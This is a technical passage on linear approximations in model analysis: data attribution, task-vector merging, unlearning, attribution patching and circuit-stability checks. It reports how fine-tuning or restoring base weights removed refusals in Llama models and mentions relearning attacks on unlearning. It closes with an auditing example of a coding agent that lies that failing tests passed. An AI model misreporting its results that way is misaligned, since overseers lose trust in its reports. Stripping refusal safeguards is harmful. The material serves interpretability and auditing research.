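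TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a tangent model for data attribution. For a classifier, it works as follows.

1. Take the log-odds of the correct answer as the output and linearize it around the final parameters. Training then looks like logistic regression with the gradients as inputs.
2. Shorten each example's gradient to a few thousand numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products.
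3. Estimate the effect of training example i on a query z as φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Here φ is a shortened gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example i.
4. Average over several separately trained models.

The last factor gives little weight to examples the model gets right with confidence. The rest is close to an influence function with a Gauss-Newton Hessian, but the projection makes the matrix small enough to invert.

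In Ilyas and Engstrom's retraining tests, TRAK's linear datamodeling score was at most 0.25, probably in part because of training noise. Because TRAK holds the final gradients fixed, it can't account for how they would change if an example that helped the network learn a feature were removed.

FreeShap, introduced in *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), linearizes around the pretrained parameters instead. It estimates each example's Shapley value, the average improvement from adding that example to training sets of every size. Computing this exactly would take a huge number of fine-tuning runs, so FreeShap computes the kernel once and then runs a separate kernel regression for each subset, using only that subset's rows and columns. Wang and colleagues report that it did better than other methods at attribution and at finding wrong labels. Its use as a substitute for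 fine-tuning rests largely on findings that the two have similar accuracy, and the AG News results cast doubt on that evidence.

### Merging models by adding weight differences

A task vector is the difference τ = θ* − θ₀ between a model's parameters after and before fine-tuning on a task. Developers add several task vectors to the original model to combine skills, or subtract one to remove a behavior. In a linearized network, adding several task vectors changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects. This can fail in the original network. For example, if f = ab starts at a = b = 1, adding either τ₁ = (1, 0) or τ₂ = (0, 1) raises the output from 1 to 2. The linear prediction for adding both is 3, but the true output is 4.

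Developers also want each task vector to leave the network's outputs on other tasks unchanged, a property called weight disentanglement. In a linearized network, this requires ∇f(x)·τ₂ = 0 for every input x from the first task. Linearity removes the cross term in the example above but doesn't make this product zero, so *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearized fine-tuning to discourage interference between tasks.

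Some work on merging assumes linearity. For example, *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) explicitly assumes it for small task vectors, while the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the assumption may fail when the parameters have moved far. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues imposed linearity by fine-tuning the linearized version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to the survey, this raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points when they added task vectors and improved results by up to 13 points when they subtracted them.

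Those improvements come from models trained to be linear, so they don't show whether ordinary task vectors add linearly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts this approach with plugging an ordinary task vector into the linearized network after fine-tuning, which gives lower accuracy on the individual tasks. A developer who has only the finished checkpoints can't redo the fine-tuning and has to test the merged model directly.

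### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of part of the training data, such as private records or dangerous instructions, without retraining from scratch. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a method that linearizes the network around its trained parameters and then estimates, in one step, the parameters that retraining would produce. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses another approach, in which the developer trains a network on public data, linearizes it around the resulting parameters, and fits only the linear model to users' data. Deleting a user's data is then much simpler, because the model in use is itself linear in the parameters fitted to that data.

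Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, tested linear predictions on ordinary networks. They studied methods that raise the loss on the data to forget while keeping it low on the rest, and predicted the final gap between each method's outputs and those of a retrained model. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the predictions correlated with the true gaps at 0.89 to 0.98 for the forgotten data and 0.72 to 0.97 for a sample of the rest. The relative errors were still 25% to 84%, so the predictions matched the pattern of the gaps much better than their size.

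These tests also favored the linear model. Zhao and colleagues started from the retrained model and looked at solutions within 0.005 of it in parameter distance. A developer starts from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues show that unlearning from there can end at a different solution, where the prediction fails. The prediction was also uninformative for methods that only raise the loss on the forgotten data, because their solutions lie far from the retrained model.

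For Llama-3.2-1B, scores computed before unlearning partly predicted which examples' outputs would later differ most from the retrained model's. The rank correlations between the scores and these differences were 0.26 to 0.49 for the data to keep and 0.14 to 0.29 for the data to forget. That is better than chance, but no better than ranking examples by their loss or gradient norm. The scores didn't predict how large the differences would be.

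*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies a first-order expansion to the related risk that further training could restore the forgotten knowledge. The expansion is around the parameters before unlearning and holds only close to them, but an attacker can keep training and may move the parameters outside that range.

### Side effects of fine-tuning on safeguards

Springer and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can degrade safeguards even when the first gradient has no component along the parameter directions that the safeguards depend on. This can happen even in an exactly linear network. Suppose two training examples have the gradients (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the second coordinate is a direction that affects refusals. Both outputs start at 0 and have a target of 1. With squared error, the first step is along (3, 0), so it does not change the second coordinate. But the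 only parameters that fit both examples are (2/3, 1/3), so training must eventually change that coordinate.

A tangent model predicts this drift because it follows training to the end. Nonzero kernel entries also give an early warning of it. A refusal prompt with the gradient (0, 1) has a kernel entry of 1 with the first example and −1 with the second, so the two examples' effects on it cancel in the first step but not afterward. If every entry between the refusal prompts and the training examples were zero, lazy fine-tuning couldn't change the refusals to first order. This guarantee would no longer hold once training changed the gradients.

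Predictions from the model before fine-tuning have had some success in tests on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each evaluation prompt was from the center of the fine-tuning data in the base model's representations. Prompts closer to the center got more malicious answers after real fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A lazy model with a kernel that falls off with distance would produce this pattern, but so could a model whose features changed a lot, as long as training affected nearby prompts most. Li and colleagues didn't compute a tangent model that could distinguish these explanations.

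## Choosing checks for a linear estimate

A researcher checking a linear estimate can usually run only a few exact interventions, so they choose which ones to run based on which error would most undermine the conclusion.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the step | Finite-step error, and derivative error once the steps are small | Target mismatch | One rerun per step size |
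| Exact interventions on top-ranked items | Estimates that are too high | Items with scores that are too low | One rerun per item and prompt |
| Exact interventions on a random sample of the rest | Common misses | Rare misses | One rerun per item and prompt |
| Joint interventions | Redundancy and other interactions | Interactions in untested groups | One rerun per group and prompt |
| Repeated runs and prompts | Noise and dependence on wording | Errors that recur every time | The whole analysis again |
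| Random controls | Results that almost anything would produce | Real effects with the wrong interpretation | One rerun per control |
| Models with known mechanisms | A method that finds the wrong answer | Failures that appear only in larger models | Training the models once |

The checks apply to all five uses of linearization. For influence functions, an exact intervention means retraining on altered data. For neural tangent models, measuring how much the kernel changed serves a similar purpose to halving the step. For steering vectors, the usual random control is a random vector of the same length.

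### Two step sizes

If a response is linear, halving the step halves the effect. For x² at x = 1, a step of 2 increases the function by 8, but a step of 1 increases it by 3, not 4, so the response is curved.

The exact effects of the full step (D) and half the step (D½) can also test the slope. If the curvature is purely quadratic, 4D½ − D equals the slope times the full step. Here that is 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, which matches the tangent's prediction. A linear estimate of 3.6 would therefore have a derivative error as well as a finite-step error.

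Halving the step once isn't always enough to check a slope. In the saturated attention head, where a patch moves the gap between two scores from 6 to −2, the full step changes the attention weight by −0.878 and half of it by −0.117. From these two changes, the formula estimates a slope of +0.41 per full step, but the tangent's value of −0.020 is correct. The formula fails because the curve isn't quadratic over such a long step. At a thirty-second of the step, the true change is −0.00070, much closer to the tangent's prediction of −0.00062. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can flag curvature without any reruns, though it misses some errors and raises false alarms.

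### What 300 random patches can rule out

To find components that the estimate scored too low, a researcher has to patch some from further down the list.

Suppose a model has a million low-scoring components. A researcher decides what counts as a large effect, patches 300 of the components at random, and finds no large effects. If a share p of the million had large effects, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is 0.049. So at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the components, or 10,000, could still have large effects.

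If n sampled patches show no large effects, the 95% upper limit on the share of components with large effects is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to ten components in a million would take about 300,000 patches. Ruling out even one such component would take 950,000, because a smaller sample would have less than a 95% chance of including it. If one of the 300 patches does show a large effect, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 16,000 components.

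It helps to sample where misses are most likely. If 10,000 of the million components are queries and keys of saturated heads, a sample of 300 from the whole model will include about three of them. If a separate sample of 300 from that group shows no large effects, this limits the misses there to about 100. The diagnostic that accompanies AtP\* gets more information from each rerun by patching many components together, but it assumes that their effects add.

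### Patching components together

The simplest test of additivity is to patch component A alone, component B alone, and then both. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the components interact. Twenty heads make 190 pairs to test. As *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out, testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is just over a million for 20 heads.

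Exact single effects can mislead when components interact, as GPT-2 Small's name-copying heads and their backups do. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that standard patching gave the backups an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. A linear estimate that ranked the backups first would score well against those numbers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patched components in randomly drawn sets while holding some later components at their original values so they couldn't compensate. The primary heads then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These scores better describe the heads' roles in the normal computation, but the standard figure is still the one that predicts the effect of patching the primary heads when the rest of the model can adjust.

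Accurate estimates of individual effects don't show that a circuit is complete, either. If two heads can each produce the right answer alone, a circuit that contains only one of them passes the usual faithfulness test, but patching that circuit leaves the behavior intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the behavior disappears when they patch the circuit itself. They subtract the average damage to other tasks, since patching a general-purpose component could disable almost any behavior.

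Arora and colleagues tested a safeguard by restoring 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together to their values in the base model. The model stopped refusing requests but kept its capabilities. Refusals evidently depended on those weights, but the other 99% may also play a part.

### How much circuits change with prompts and settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied the stability of circuits found with edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients over blends of the two prompts. They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 Small, where the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

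Averaging reduces this noise slowly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge that is 5% above the cutoff for inclusion could easily fall below it with a different set of prompts.

One study measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Across GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the index averaged 0.56 when the prompts were resampled with replacement. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that means about 72 shared edges. The index averaged 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The study tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples.

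Changing the settings could affect the circuit much more. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations it used. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, which means they shared only three edges. Yet their predictions differed from the full model's on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%.

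The paraphrasing result may be too reassuring. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for individual prompts and compared them across sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. An average over many templates can be stable even if it describes none of them well, so a researcher should also repeat the analysis on each template. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation from resampling, but not the variation between templates, by multiplying each gradient by the activation's change over that part of the path.

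Circuits with different edges can still use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models, some found with common words and others with rare words. The circuits looked different, but the edges specific to one set of words also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most sets shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also warn that many tests keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections instead of only the selected edges, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

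This reassurance covers changes in the input, but an auditor may also choose different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two analysts using the same tool on the same model would reach the same conclusion. The study varied seven settings, such as the metric and the type of replacement activation, on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion, from 41% of these combinations, was that many early-layer components produced the behavior. The next most common, at 28%, was that a few late-layer components did.

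Some of that disagreement arises because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and the metrics measure different things. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked just which part of the model was responsible, conclusions still differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Changing the sample of prompts hardly affected these broad conclusions. A claim about a region of the model can therefore be stable under resampling even if the list of edges isn't, but it may still depend on the analyst's settings.

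### Random controls and tests of circuit claims

In Mahale's study, the average overlap between circuits was about 45 times what chance would produce, so beating a random control can be very easy, and failing to beat one is more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking the whole method by running it on networks with randomized weights. If the method finds equally convincing explanations there, its explanations can't be evidence of something the trained model learned.

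Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- Equivalence holds if the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence holds if, once someone knocks out the circuit, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's.
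- Minimality holds if removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into a model passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges without making it less faithful. Still, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits had captured something real about the model, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of its edges.

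A pass in the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than a failure. The claim is the null hypothesis in both tests, so a circuit can pass because there were too few prompts to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

### Benchmarks with known or measured answers

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalized the network when its output did not change as the intended algorithm's would. They also penalized any change in output when they swapped activations outside the circuit.

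On 16 of these models, EAP-IG identified the right edges about as well as ACDC, which patches edges exactly, while plain EAP did poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because of the training method, so the test may exaggerate EAP's weakness. Each model also performs only one task, so the benchmark is better for ruling out a bad method than for showing that a method works on a large language model.

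The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly uses ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore measure the faithfulness f of circuits of many sizes, where 0 means no better than replacing every component and 1 means the same performance as the full model. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1. High CPR and low CMD are better. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these scores on hidden test data:

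| Task and model | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Newer methods score higher. Zhang and Wang found that five curvature-corrected sub-steps beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings. By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, led the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a score for every component by repeatedly replacing the low-scoring ones and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's behavior. Its first update is essentially an attribution-patching estimate, and further training moves the scores beyond that linear approximation.

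A CPR of 5.6 means that the average circuit favors the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, not that MAttr explains the model almost three times as well as its rival. Half of the score comes from circuits that contain at least half of the model. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because f must reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. CMD is more relevant for an auditor who wants to describe the model as it is.

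MIB also includes one model with a known IOI circuit. On that model, EAP identified the circuit's edges with an AUC of 0.73, and two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching of single edges scored only 0.28, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because exact patching is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of changing one edge may not predict the effect of changing many together.

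### The exact intervention as a reference

An exact intervention measures an effect without approximation, but the researcher still has to choose which effect to measure. In IOI, replacing a name in the contrasting prompt with a random one makes patching measure how the model distinguishes the right name from a random name, whereas swapping the prompt's two names makes it measure how the model distinguishes those two names from each other.

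The choice of metric also affects the result. Suppose the right answer leads the only alternative by 10 logits, and a patch cuts the lead to 5. The patch removes half of the effect measured in logits, but it lowers the probability of the right answer only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The metric was the most influential choice in Mahale's study, although holding it fixed lowered the rate of disagreement only from 73% to 59%.

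The patched state may also be one that no prompt could produce. A component's value from another prompt is realistic on its own, but the other components still have their values from the original prompt. Setting activations to zero usually takes the model even further from its normal states. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes an EAP-IG circuit for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B that contains 371 of the model's 528 components. The circuit had a perfect score when the components outside it took their values from the contrasting prompt, but only 0.35 when they were set to zero. Gupta and colleagues found that even in InterpBench models, components outside the known circuit could matter under zero ablation, possibly because they supply a constant that the rest of the network depends on.

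An estimate can therefore match exact patching perfectly and still have a target mismatch. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in training experiments under the name "construct validity". Researchers often study how much private data a model memorizes by fine-tuning it on that data several times, since repeating pretraining would take too much computation. But models memorize more from repeated fine-tuning than from seeing a text once in pretraining, so even a perfectly run experiment overestimates how much private data the model memorizes in pretraining.

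### Matching the check to the conclusion

Suppose an auditor is studying a coding agent that sometimes tells users its tests passed when they failed. The auditor has pairs of prompts that are identical except that in one the user mentions a deadline, and this makes the agent lie. Let M be the logit of "passed" minus the logit of "failed". M averages 4 with the deadline and −2 without it, a difference of 6. Attribution patching then estimates, for each of a million components, how much M would change if that component took its value from the prompt without a deadline.

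1. **Sign.** To claim that a certain head promotes the lie, the auditor patches that head exactly on 20 new pairs. If M falls on all 20, then at 95% confidence the head fails to promote the lie on at most 14% of such pairs.
2. **Ranking.** To name the ten most important components, the auditor patches the top 1,000 exactly, ranks them again, and repeats this with resampled and reworded prompts. The auditor also patches 300 of the others at random. If none of these has a larger effect than the tenth component, about 10,000 others still could, so the report should call the ten "the largest effects found".
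3. **Magnitude.** The exact effects of the ten components add up to 3.6, which suggests that they account for 60% of the deadline's effect. When the auditor patches all ten together, M falls by only 2.4, so the figure should be 40%. Ten random components serve as a control. M is still 1.6 after the joint patch, so the agent would usually still say "passed", and the auditor should report that too.
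4. **Absence.** The remaining 1.6 shows that other components contribute to the lie. Suppose the auditor adds components until patching 50 of them together brings M down to −1.9. On these prompts, nearly all of the deadline's average effect then passes through those 50, although earlier components could still matter by changing what the 50 do. The agent could also have other ways to lie. A prompt that offers a reward instead of setting a deadline might use different components, so the auditor would have to test that separately.
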